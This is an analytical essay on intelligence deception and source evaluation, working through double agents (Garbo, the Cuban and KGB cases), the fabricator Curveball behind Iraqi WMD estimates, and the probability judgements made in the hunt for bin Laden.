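A report from an honest agent who is right nine times in ten has a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose an agent reports that an attack is coming, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy controls him and has him always report the opposite of the truth. If an attack is coming, only an honest agent would report it, so the probability of the report is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If no attack is coming, an honest agent might report one by mistake (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) and a controlled agent certainly would (0.2), so the probability is 0.28. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6. If the chance of control is 50 per cent, the ratio is about 0.8, and the report is slight evidence that no attack is coming.

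Making the honest agent more accurate hardly helps. Even if he never made a mistake, a 20 per cent chance of control would limit the ratio to 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. More agents do not help much either if one enemy service may be running them all:

| Chance of enemy control | Likelihood ratio of one agent's report | Ratio if three agents agree, and all are honest or all controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 729 |
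| 5% | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Real controlled agents tell the truth nearly all the time, because an enemy who caught an agent who always lied could simply believe the opposite of what he reported. An agent's record is therefore a poor guide to his loyalty. An honest agent who is right nine times in ten has only a 35 per cent chance of getting ten reports in a row right, while a controlled agent who is still passing true material to build trust can do it every time. Ten correct reports should therefore raise a 20 per cent suspicion that an agent is controlled to about 42 per cent. In practice a careful service would add a few mistakes, and the analyst could then learn almost nothing about the agent's loyalty from his record.

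### Garbo and the Normandy landings

During the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, caught German spies in Britain and used many of them to send false reports to Germany, an operation known as the Double-Cross System. John Masterman, the Oxford historian who chaired the committee in charge of it, wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country", as quoted in *OSS Double Agent Operations*, an article on the American wartime equivalent. British codebreakers were reading German intelligence messages, so MI5 could often check what the Germans made of the reports.

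The system's most famous agent was a Spaniard, Juan Pujol. According to The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*, he offered to spy for Britain in January 1941, after his chicken farm had failed, but the British turned him down. He then persuaded the Germans to take him on, hoping to become a double agent. From Lisbon, he sent them reports of imaginary travels around Britain, including a claim that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. The British saw his reports in decrypted German messages. According to HistoryNet, some of the convoys he invented were so close to real ones that the British began hunting for a spy in Britain.

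Britain accepted him in 1942 and gave him the code name Garbo. The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* describes how he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, built up a wide network of imaginary sub-agents. They also sent the Germans accurate information when it was too late to be useful. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo posted an accurate report about an invasion convoy, and MI5 made sure it was delayed. The Germans praised the report but regretted that it had arrived too late.

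In January 1944 the Germans told Pujol that they expected a large invasion of Europe and relied on him for news of it. MI5's *Agent GARBO* counts more than 500 radio messages between him and the German station in Madrid from then until D-Day, 6 June. His messages supported Operation Fortitude, which aimed mainly to convince the Germans that the principal landing would be in the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. Pujol and other double agents reported on the units of a largely fictitious American army group in south-east England, while radio operators imitated its signals.

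A few hours before the first troops landed in Normandy, MI5 had Garbo send a genuine warning. It was too late to help the defenders, and because the German radio operators in Madrid were not listening, Garbo could reproach the Germans for missing it. Those who believe Ashraf Marwan was an Egyptian double agent think his late warning to Israel was the same trick.

In his most important message, sent on 9 June, Garbo told the Germans that "the present attack was a large scale diversionary operation", intended to draw their reserves away before a second assault, probably in the Pas-de-Calais. The Local quotes the text from the released files. The message reached Hitler's headquarters, and on 10 June the German command halted the 1st SS Panzer Division, which had orders to go to Normandy. After the war Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command, told a British interviewer that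 he was almost certain the message had caused the halt. Germany awarded Garbo the Iron Cross.

The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* states that the Germans diverted 22 divisions to Calais because of Garbo. That exaggerates his effect. Most of the divisions there were already guarding that coast before he sent the message, so at most he helped keep them there. Michael Howard, the official historian of British deception, and Christopher Andrew, who wrote MI5's authorised history, both consider the double agents crucial to misleading the Germans. Mary Kathryn Barbier, in a 2007 book on Fortitude, was more doubtful about how much the deception contributed to the Allied success.

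Her doubts are reasonable, because German generals had expected a landing near Calais long before Fortitude. It offered the shortest crossing and the shortest road to Germany. Many of the infantry divisions there had little transport, and Allied bombing had wrecked bridges and railways on the way to Normandy. Some would have stayed where they were, or arrived late, even if Garbo had sent nothing. The halted panzer division is the best evidence that he changed a decision, but it rests partly on Keitel's memory, and the Germans had other reports of a second landing. The deception's main effect was probably to prolong the mistaken expectation of a landing near Calais, which the Normandy landings might otherwise have ended.

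German analysts had few ways to discover the mistake. MI5 controlled their agents in Britain, much of the radio traffic they heard was staged, and their aircraft could rarely photograph southern England. These three kinds of evidence seemed to agree, but the British supplied or restricted all of them.

The deception was risky for the Allies too, because one double agent, code-named Treasure, had arranged a secret signal with the Germans to show that she was under British control. She never used it. If she had, the Germans might have begun to doubt the other agents and taken reports pointing to Calais as evidence that the landing would be in Normandy.

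### The Cuban double agents

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer posted to Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and defected to American diplomats. He told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was really working for Fidel Castro, as Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*. Some had been loyal to Castro from the start, and Cuban intelligence had turned the others later. Brian Latell, a former US national intelligence officer for Latin America, put the number at about four dozen and wrote that Castro had run them personally, according to MercoPress (2012).

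A former American counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a senior intelligence officer and might be misleading the CIA. But Aspillaga said he had taken part in at least 55 operations against the agency, and he gave it names and dates it could check.

The best confirmation came from the Cuban government. A month after the defection, it began a television series that showed American diplomats picking up bags in the woods outside Havana, apparently unaware of the camera. Ten self-declared double agents then held a press conference, which the Los Angeles Times described in *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*. They displayed radios hidden in a picnic basket and toolboxes, and hollow rocks in which they said the CIA had left money. One said the agency had awarded him a medal. The film and equipment are better evidence than the speeches, because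 the Cuban government had reason to boast and the ten also accused the CIA of spreading dengue fever, based only on questions the agency had asked them about health. Castro lost little by exposing these agents, since Aspillaga could already identify them.

Anderson and Van Atta's CIA sources said the double agents' false reports had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan, but the columnists did not identify any decision that depended on them. The table above helps explain why the deception lasted so long. If a Cuban official's report seemed doubtful, the CIA could compare it with another agent's, but Castro's officers could make sure the two agreed.

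Double agents also deceived the CIA in East Germany. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, wrote that by the late 1980s he knew that every CIA agent in the country was a double agent. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports both his claim and an admission by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, that double agents in Cuba and East Germany had "duped" the agency. Wolf may have been boasting, but Gates had no reason to support his claim.

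### A false volunteer in Moscow

Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of more than a dozen Soviet agents in 1985, also told the KGB which of its false volunteers the CIA had seen through, and later coached it on how to improve them. According to Orleans's reconstruction from published accounts in *Beautiful in Another Context* (2025), the KGB then sent an officer named Aleksandr Zhomov to give the CIA an explanation for the loss of its agents that would keep it from looking for a traitor.

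Zhomov supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. In May 1987 he approached the CIA's station chief, Jack Downing, on the night train to Leningrad and gave him documents and an offer to spy. In June he warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to waste the CIA's time, and they appeared over the following months. He also delivered a complete and accurate list of the agents the CIA had lost in 1985 and 1986, but falsely claimed that skilful KGB surveillance and careless American methods had exposed them all.

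Zhomov was hard to test because he controlled every contact. Downing had to leave his car unlocked outside a restaurant or cinema each Friday, and about once a month Zhomov put papers in the briefcase inside. The two never had a long conversation. Zhomov's rank also protected him, because many CIA officers believed the KGB never used its own staff officers as bait, for fear they might really defect. Ames probably told the KGB about this belief.

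The CIA doubted Zhomov from the start but ran him anyway, reasoning that even if he was false, his reports would show what the KGB wanted it to believe. He avoided difficult questions, saying that he was saving his best information until he reached America, but he never asked when he could leave. He had said he wanted to escape because his marriage was failing, but in late 1989 a KGB defector told the CIA that Zhomov was happily married. By the spring of 1990, the five people at headquarters who knew of the case were holding straw polls on his loyalty, and a majority believed in him in only about half of them.

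The CIA settled the question by offering to smuggle him out through Estonia in July 1990. He accepted a forged passport but did not come. Orleans finds no evidence that his story persuaded the CIA to rule out a traitor, though it may have given Ames more time. By November 1989 the agency had several suspects, including Ames, whom the FBI arrested in February 1994.

### The tainted reports

After Ames's arrest, a team examined what else the KGB had done with his information. John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, announced the result in October 1995 in his *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*. Some of the most sensitive reports the CIA had sent to senior officials came from agents it knew or suspected were controlled by the KGB or its Russian successor, and it had not told the officials this.

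Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* reports the figures Deutch gave in December. The CIA had sent out 35 reports from known double agents without a proper warning, and another 60 from agents it had some suspicions about. Three of the 95 went to the president. Intelligence sources mostly blamed a few officers in the Soviet division who prepared reports for circulation, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Some of those officers apparently thought they had removed the disinformation and that the rest was worth having.

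They may have been right about some of the reports, because a good controlled channel passes on a lot of true information. But they had no reliable way to separate true reports from false ones, and they withheld the one fact that readers needed to judge for themselves. A Pentagon official could reasonably assign a report a likelihood ratio of 9 when the officer who sent it had reason to put the ratio near 1.

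The reports encouraged Americans to overestimate Russian military power. Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) recounts that Deutch told Congress they had "a substantial role" in shaping the debate. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said the reports might have cost billions of dollars in needless weapons. Intelligence officials answered that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon on the word of one spy. The damage assessment found that the reports' effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin". It found no major case in which the Soviets had manipulated American arms control negotiators. The CIA had an interest in finding little damage, but a Pentagon review also found no purchase that the tainted reports alone had shaped. On this evidence, the KGB strengthened a belief that many Americans already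 held but changed few decisions.

### Defences and their cost

The best protection is evidence that the same enemy cannot control. A second agent in Havana was of little use for checking the first, but a defector who had run the double agents could expose them all. Physical evidence is also harder to fake than a written report, and the 1962 photographs of San Cristóbal did not depend on the honesty of any Cuban witness. Intercepted messages can be better still, because they may show what the other side privately thinks of an agent. MI5 had that advantage over the Germans, and through Ames the KGB had something close to it over the CIA.

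Orleans lists other tests, including polygraphs, surveillance of the agent and questions that a controlled agent could not answer without harming the service he really worked for. Almost none were practical in Moscow, where the CIA could not follow Zhomov or question him for an hour. The agency began developing a formal system for validating agents in 1987 and introduced it in 1991. False agents can endanger officers as well as supply false reports. In 2009 a Jordanian whom the CIA believed was its own agent killed seven of its officers and contractors with a suicide bomb in Afghanistan.

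Every test will also reject some honest people. Suppose that 100 volunteers approach a service and the enemy controls 20 of them. A test that catches 18 of the 20 but wrongly fails a fifth of the honest ones will turn away 34 people, 16 of them genuine. The chance that an accepted agent is controlled drops from 20 per cent to 3, and the likelihood ratio of his reports rises from 2.6 to almost 7. But any of the 16 genuine volunteers turned away might have been another Tolkachev, whom the CIA rebuffed for a year because it feared a trap.

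The CIA has both rejected genuine volunteers and trusted false ones. James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence until 1974, believed that almost all Soviet volunteers were provocations, and operations against the Soviet Union nearly stopped. In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, reviewed the volunteers Angleton had condemned and found that most had probably been genuine. After Angleton left, according to Paul Redmond, a later counterintelligence chief, many officers refused to believe that their own agents could be false, especially when promotions were at stake. Gerber had also noticed that none of the false volunteers in his study was a KGB staff officer. His colleagues turned this into a rule that the KGB would not use a staff officer as a false volunteer, which later helped Zhomov.

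In 1989, Zhomov's reports about false volunteers apparently led the CIA to disregard Sergey Fedorenko, a former Soviet academic, as a possible KGB plant, although he was telling the truth.

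## False sources acting alone: Curveball and Iraq's weapons

Aleksandr Zhomov lied to the CIA because the KGB told him to. A fabricator makes up reports on his own initiative, for money, safety or a cause. This makes him harder to expose in one respect. MI5 could read German messages about its double agents, and a defector could name Castro's, but one man's own lie may not be recorded in any file. A service that tests a fabricator for enemy control will correctly find none, and may wrongly take that as evidence that he is honest.

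Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany, is the best-documented example. Intelligence officers called him Curveball. The fullest account of his case is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of its report. President George W. Bush appointed the commission, and Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, led it.

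### From Germany to the United Nations

In early 2000 Curveball told Germany's BND that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants to evade UN inspectors. He said his office had started the programme in 1995, that one plant had begun production in 1997, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

The BND refused to let the Americans question Curveball. It told them he would not speak to Americans and said several times that he spoke no English. It passed its accounts of the interviews to the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the US Defense Department. That service circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

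One American did meet Curveball. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA came to check him for signs of exposure to a germ weapon or vaccination against one. The results were inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a terrible hangover.

Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether Curveball had seen what he described. It considered itself only a "conduit" and left analysts to judge whether the reports were true. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre found them technically sound and consistent with what they knew about Iraq, but Curveball was a chemical engineer and could have known enough to invent reports that met this test.

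In early 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Two services had pointed out in 2001 that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the mobile plants took at one site. The analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive those watching by satellite.

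Meanwhile the American intelligence agencies grew more confident that Iraq had biological weapons. In 1999 they judged that Iraq was "probably continuing work" on them. In December 2000 they wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced some, but that they could not confirm it. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which senators had requested for their debate on authorising war, the agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They added that most parts of the programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. The WMD Commission found that they had based these judgements largely on Curveball.

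### How one source came to look like several

The agencies said their information about the mobile plants came from multiple sources. There were four, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each. One of the others, a second asylum seeker, took back his statement after the invasion. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report or attach a warning to it, so analysts started using it again in July.

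Curveball's reports also gained weight through repetition. The commission noted that a daily run of reports on one topic looks like confirmation even when they all come from the same person. Several foreign services had endorsed Curveball's main claims, but they were judging the same man's story. His reports also affected judgments about Iraqi chemical weapons, which he had not reported on. A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about those weapons was "built on" their confidence about biological ones.

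Senior CIA officers did not realise how much depended on Curveball. In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, the head of the agency's European division, asked a German intelligence officer over lunch for access to him. By Drumheller's account, the German answered that Curveball was crazy and might be a fabricator, and that seeing him would be a waste of time. Drumheller passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agency had other sources.

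On 19 December one of Drumheller's subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. She pointed out that his reporting had improved markedly over time and then declined after Germany let him stay. This is what one would expect from a man who was trading stories for residence. An analyst from the weapons centre defended him just as firmly, and the official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst. His memorandum the next day gave five reasons for believing Curveball:

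| Reason given | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| His reports were detailed and technical | He understood the engineering |
| Other intelligence confirmed facilities he described | The places existed |
| UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents about "mobile fermentation" | Iraq had considered the idea |
| American contractors had reproduced his design, and it worked | Such a plant was possible |
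| A second émigré had reported a mobile plant | Something, if the second man had access himself |

The first four would have been true even if a competent engineer had invented the programme, but the fifth depended on the asylum seeker who later recanted.

By then, Secretary of State Colin Powell was preparing to present the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. Drumheller said he had warned CIA director George Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, about Curveball before the speech. Both denied it. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but found no evidence that anyone told Powell.

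On 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech to the Security Council, CIA supervisors received an e-mail setting out the concerns of the officer who had met Curveball in 2000. *The Dots Never Existed* quotes a CIA official's reply that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*, the official added that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". There is no sign that anyone gave that warning. The next day, Powell said the United States had "first-hand descriptions of biological weapons factories on wheels" from an eyewitness, as quoted in Commonweal (2011).

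### How the story collapsed

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for forbidden weapons, found no evidence of mobile biological weapons plants. Troops had captured two suspicious trailers, and Curveball picked out parts in photographs that were like those he had described. The CIA announced in May 2003 that the trailers were probably biological weapons plants, but the survey group concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

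CIA analysts in Iraq then checked Curveball's history. The people he had named as the project's designers did not know who he was. His supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret work began. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain how trailers got past the six-foot wall. The agency withdrew his reports that spring.

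In February 2011 Curveball admitted to the Guardian that he had made up the mobile plants to help bring down Saddam, as Common Dreams (2011) reported. The CIA had suspected that his motive was asylum. He may have had both motives, but the timing of his reports supports the CIA's explanation, and wanting to topple a dictator is the more flattering one. He also claimed that the BND had confronted him with a denial from his former boss and kept taking him seriously even after he backed down, according to DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report*. This would be damning if true, but the claim comes from a proven liar. The German side remains less clear than the American one, partly because the commission interviewed neither Curveball nor his German handlers, as the Los Angeles Times noted in 2005.

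### Too few sources or too strong a belief

One explanation for the failure is poor collection. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the American agencies had no sources of their own on Iraqi weapons after UN inspectors left in 1998. The agencies relied instead on a bad source, Curveball, and had little to check his claims against. The WMD Commission concluded that a lying source is worse than none, a remark quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

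Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, put more weight on the inference analysts drew from Saddam's behaviour. Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programmes from inspectors and kept obstructing them while sanctions ruined his economy, so it was plausible that he still had something to hide. Jervis argued that better methods would have made the analysts less certain, but would probably not have led them to the truth. On this view, they would have been wrong even without Curveball.

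The rest of the October 2002 estimate supports Jervis, because the agencies made similar mistakes where Curveball had little or no part. In January 1999, a year before his first report, they had written that they believed Iraq had stocks of chemical weapons. In 2002 they added that Iraq was producing more, mainly because of satellite pictures of a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used to move such weapons. The trucks seemed busier from March 2002, but that was also when American satellites began photographing the sites more often. Most agencies also believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, largely because it was buying aluminium tubes, though these had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in its ordinary rockets.

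The CIA later reconstructed how Saddam had made Iraq look guilty, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) summarises the agency's conclusions. When Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991, it also destroyed the records that could have proved it had done so. After Hussein Kamel's defection, each admission Iraq made convinced inspectors that it was hiding more.

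This excuses the analysts' suspicion but not their high confidence. A CIA memorandum interpreted years of fruitless searches for the mobile plants as a sign that they were "well hidden". Suppose an analyst was 80 per cent sure that the plants existed and thought that, if they did, each of five separate searches had a 30 per cent chance of finding one. If all five failed, the analyst's confidence should have fallen to about 40 per cent. An analyst who decides after each failure that the plants must be impossible to find will stay at 80 per cent.

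The commission accepted that the original hypothesis was reasonable, but found that analysts had become so committed to it that they demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons. It blamed this presumption, more than the shortage of sources or bad management, for the agencies' willingness to rely on Curveball. His reporting seems to have made a large difference, since the agencies suspected a germ weapons programme before it began and were sure of one afterwards.

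It is much harder to show that Curveball caused the war. Jervis wrote that the Bush administration "would not be deflected by new information" because it had already settled on its policy, according to E-International Relations' *Why Did 'Intelligence' Fail Britain and America in Iraq?*. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* adds that the public campaign for war began before the agencies wrote their estimate. Curveball probably decided what the agencies believed about germ weapons, and he gave Powell his most vivid evidence, but nobody has shown that Bush would have called off the invasion without him.

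### What a source closer to Saddam reported

In September 2002 the CIA obtained information, through an intermediary, that supposedly came from a senior Iraqi with direct access to Saddam. According to Reuters' *Saddam's foreign minister was CIA source* (2006), NBC later identified him as Naji Sabri, the foreign minister, and reported that he had received more than $100,000 in a deal arranged by France and that his information had proved more accurate than the CIA's estimates. Drumheller said on television that Sabri had reported no active programme for weapons of mass destruction. In Dawn's *CIA warned Bush of no weapons in Iraq*, he recalled that the officials preparing for war said they were no longer interested.

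Three Republican members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence disagreed after looking at the CIA's records of the case. In a statement attached to the committee's 2006 report, they wrote that the source had described Iraq as "aggressively and covertly" developing a nuclear weapon and as producing chemical ones. But he had also said that Iraqi scientists were only dabbling in biological weapons, with limited success. The senators spoke only for themselves, and the committee had not finished its inquiry, but records made in 2002 are better evidence than Drumheller's memory in 2006. The records are also partly consistent with NBC's version, because the source was closer to the truth about biological weapons than the October estimate was.

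The CIA considered the report too sensitive to share with most analysts and sent it to a few senior officials. The specialists who trusted Curveball therefore could not weigh it against his story. Tenet said in 2004 that the report had strengthened his view of the danger from Iraq. When CIA officers interviewed the senior Iraqi after the invasion, he denied saying that Iraq was making chemical weapons. The commission could not establish whether he or the intermediary was telling the truth.

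Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, might not have known whether Iraq had banned weapons, even if he was honest. Duane Clarridge, a former senior CIA officer, said Sabri could not be sure that Iraq had no germ weapons programme, according to The New York Sun's *Iraq Intermediary Confirms Report Of Pre-War Offer*. The Iraq Survey Group found that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers had known about some of his decisions to halt programmes and destroy weapons. Several Iraqi generals believed there was a plan to defend Baghdad with chemical weapons, although they had no first-hand knowledge of it, so even a senior American agent among them could have sincerely given a false report.

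A source could therefore have access to Saddam or his government without having access to the secret. Kamel had access to it because he had carried out the order to destroy the germ weapons. Curveball claimed such access, and the detail in his reports distracted analysts from the question of whether he had it. An intelligence service has to answer that question before it weighs a source's reports, because even a hundred consistent reports are worth very little if the source was never there. For Curveball, this meant finding out whether he still had his job after 1995, whether he was in Iraq in 1998 and whether a trailer could get past the wall. The CIA learned about the job and the travel only after the invasion, but its analysts had known about the wall since 2001.

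## Evidence and inference combined: locating Osama bin Laden

While some CIA analysts were relying on Curveball, others were looking for Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, who had vanished from eastern Afghanistan a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American troops killed him almost ten years later in Abbottabad, a town about 35 miles north of Pakistan's capital. The search went back and forth between collection and analysis, so it is a good test of whether one can replace the other. By the official account, the CIA neither got his address from an informer nor deduced it.

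### From a nickname to a house

Analysts reasoned that bin Laden had to stay in touch with his followers but could not safely use a telephone, so somebody must be carrying his messages. Early reports confirmed that he used couriers. A courier had to travel and might lead the CIA to bin Laden. The agency could infer what kind of person to look for, but not his name.

The name Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti came from collection. By early 2002 American intelligence was monitoring a phone linked to a man who used that name. In March the number was found in the address book of Abu Zubaydah, a captured al-Qaeda associate, and in April intercepts connected it with bin Laden's family. That summer, prisoners held by other governments described al-Kuwaiti as a close associate of bin Laden who often travelled to see him. The Senate Intelligence Committee found these details in CIA records and published them in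 its 2014 report on the agency's detention programme. But al-Kuwaiti stopped using the phone in 2002.

The best lead came in January 2004 from Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative whom Kurdish authorities had captured in northern Iraq. He told the CIA it was "well known" that bin Laden was always with al-Kuwaiti, his "closest assistant". Ghul guessed that the two lived with a family in a house somewhere in Pakistan, probably around Peshawar, and had only one or two guards.

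Other captives contradicted him. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September 11 attacks, claimed that al-Kuwaiti had settled down to family life after marrying in 2002. Abu Faraj al-Libi, who received bin Laden's messages, swore that he did not know al-Kuwaiti, although two other prisoners had said that al-Kuwaiti worked for him. In 2007 CIA analysts concluded that both men were probably protecting the courier. The inference was sound only because other sources contradicted the denials. Otherwise the analysts would have been treating both confirmation and denial as evidence of al-Kuwaiti's importance, much as others had taken failed searches in Iraq as a sign that the weapons were well hidden.

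Finding al-Kuwaiti's real name took both collection and analysis. According to the CIA (2014), a prisoner had given part of a name but claimed that its owner died in 2001. Intercepts, an agent and other prisoners later showed that the prisoner had confused al-Kuwaiti with a dead brother. The mistake did little harm, because analysts could use the brother's name to map the family and identify al-Kuwaiti.

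In 2009 American intelligence agencies compared recordings from al-Kuwaiti's old phone with newer intercepts and judged that a man in a particular part of Pakistan was probably him. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that he also told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before". In August 2010 the CIA tracked him to Abbottabad. A secret budget document published by The Intercept (2015) credits the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, with following rarely used phone numbers, and CIA analysts with tracing one of them to the house.

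The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 2015 that this account was a cover story and that a former Pakistani intelligence officer had sold the CIA bin Laden's location. The budget document is evidence against his claim, because the agencies wrote it for Congress and did not expect the public to see it, though they had a reason to praise their own methods. Outsiders cannot check every step. In January 2013, most of the official record was still secret, according to the National Security Archive.

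CIA officers had expected a small house from which they could follow the courier to bin Laden. Instead, they found a property worth about $1 million whose two owners had no visible source of wealth, according to the CIA's *The Compound* (2022). It had very high walls, barbed wire, opaque windows and no apparent telephone or internet connection. The residents burned their rubbish and kept the children out of school. The CIA then learned that another family lived there, never went out and was unknown to the neighbours. This family matched what analysts expected of bin Laden's family in hiding.

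### The dispute over coercive interrogation

From 2002 the CIA subjected some prisoners to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including sleep deprivation and waterboarding, which brings a person close to drowning. Days after bin Laden's death, its director, Leon Panetta, told senators that the tip-off about the couriers had clearly come from interviews with CIA prisoners.

The Senate Intelligence Committee rejected this, finding that the CIA was already pursuing al-Kuwaiti before any of its own prisoners mentioned him, and that Ghul gave his most accurate information before the agency coerced him. The CIA had listed nine coerced prisoners as linking al-Kuwaiti to bin Laden. Five of them had talked about him before the coercion, and three gave information that the CIA itself considered fabricated. The ninth, Abu Zubaydah, said nothing useful before 2005, and CIA officers described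 the information he gave that year as speculative.

The CIA replied that the early reports could not distinguish al-Kuwaiti from many others who had known bin Laden before the 2001 attacks. It credited Ammar al-Baluchi, Mohammed's nephew, with revealing after coercion that al-Kuwaiti carried bin Laden's messages, and said that Ghul became more specific after coercion, describing a letter that al-Kuwaiti had delivered in late 2003. The committee found nothing of substance in Ghul's later statements, but its senior Republican and his staff read the same reports and reached the opposite conclusion, according to The Washington Times (2014). Brookings' *Senate interrogation report distorts the CIA's success at foiling terrorist plots* also sides with the agency, arguing that its prisoners "pushed Kuwaiti to the top of the list".

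Neither the committee nor the CIA was neutral. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report without direct access to intercepts or agents' reports. The CIA was defending its own conduct, and weeks before the raid it had begun preparing to tell the public about "the critical nature of detainee reporting".

The dates support the committee's account of Ghul, since the CIA agrees that he named al-Kuwaiti as a likely companion of bin Laden before the coercion began. The CIA's case for al-Baluchi is weak because he admitted inventing information under coercion, later called al-Kuwaiti's work as a courier a rumour, and withdrew even that in January 2004. The CIA was right that the 2002 reports were not enough by themselves, but it was wrong to play down the old phone number, because recordings from that phone helped identify al-Kuwaiti's voice in 2009.

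The CIA also concedes that nobody can know whether the prisoners would have given the same information without coercion. That dispute is about how to collect evidence. Analysis could not have replaced the evidence, because the prisoners gave information that analysts could not have worked out themselves.

### Forty per cent or 95?

Nobody had seen bin Laden in the house. Surveillance often showed a man, whom the Americans nicknamed "the Pacer", walking round the yard. He seemed tall, like bin Laden, but the pictures did not show his face or allow a reliable measurement of his height. The CIA also had a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, run a vaccination campaign to try to get DNA from children in the house, apparently without success. In the month before the raid, satellites collected images of the property more than 387 times, according to another part of the budget published by The Intercept.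 The images helped in planning the raid but could not identify a man who stayed indoors.

President Barack Obama's advisers therefore gave him probabilities. At a meeting in March 2011, the head of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95 per cent. Most people put it at about 80, Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, at 60, and a few at 40 or even 30. A "Red Team" told to challenge the evidence gave the lowest figure. Obama found the range confusing and said, "This is 50-50. Look guys, this is a flip of the coin." A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, as WUSF (2014) reported.

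Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that such a range always implies a single number. They imagine two urns, one with 40 per cent red marbles and the other with 80 per cent. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60 per cent chance of getting a red one. If the higher figure is twice as credible as the lower, the combined estimate rises to 67 per cent. Equally credible estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent combine to give 69 per cent.

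The Red Team's estimate of 40 per cent was less credible because the team's instructions pushed the figure down. Leaving it out raises the average to 78 per cent. Also leaving out the team leader's 95, because the leader may have been too attached to the theory, brings the average back to 70. By this reasoning, Obama gave the low estimates too much weight or fell back on even odds, as people often do when a question is complicated.

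The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks Obama was only acknowledging that he had to decide without knowing, not giving a probability of one half. Obama's later figure of 55–45 suggests that he was speaking loosely. But a president still has to judge whether a raid is likely enough to succeed to justify the risk, and the average estimate is a better guide to that than accepting that the answer is unknown. The difference probably didn't matter here, since Obama ordered the raid at odds he described as even.

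Averaging made sense because the advisers had seen the same evidence. Morell attributed their disagreement to past experience, which for him included the mistaken judgements about Iraq's weapons. Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast this with a case in which two analysts each start by putting the chance of war at 5 per cent. One learns that a country is secretly importing arms and raises the estimate to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40. The average, 35 per cent, is too low because each analyst has evidence the other lacks. If the two discoveries are independent, combining them by Bayes' rule gives about 84 per cent.

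Obama's advisers had nothing comparable left to share. More discussion might have brought them all to 70 per cent, but could not have brought them to 99. The compound might instead have housed a drug dealer, another terrorist or a rich recluse, and only new evidence could rule those possibilities out.

Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to tell leaders how far an estimate might move if they wait, which they call its "responsiveness". Suppose the estimate is 70 per cent. If there is a 35 per cent chance of proving within a month that bin Laden is in the house and a 15 per cent chance of proving that he is not, waiting may be worthwhile. If the collectors have run out of ideas and the estimate can only move between 60 and 80 per cent, waiting probably isn't worthwhile. They suggest that by April 2011 the Americans had tried almost everything available, and each week of watching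 increased the risk that bin Laden would notice.

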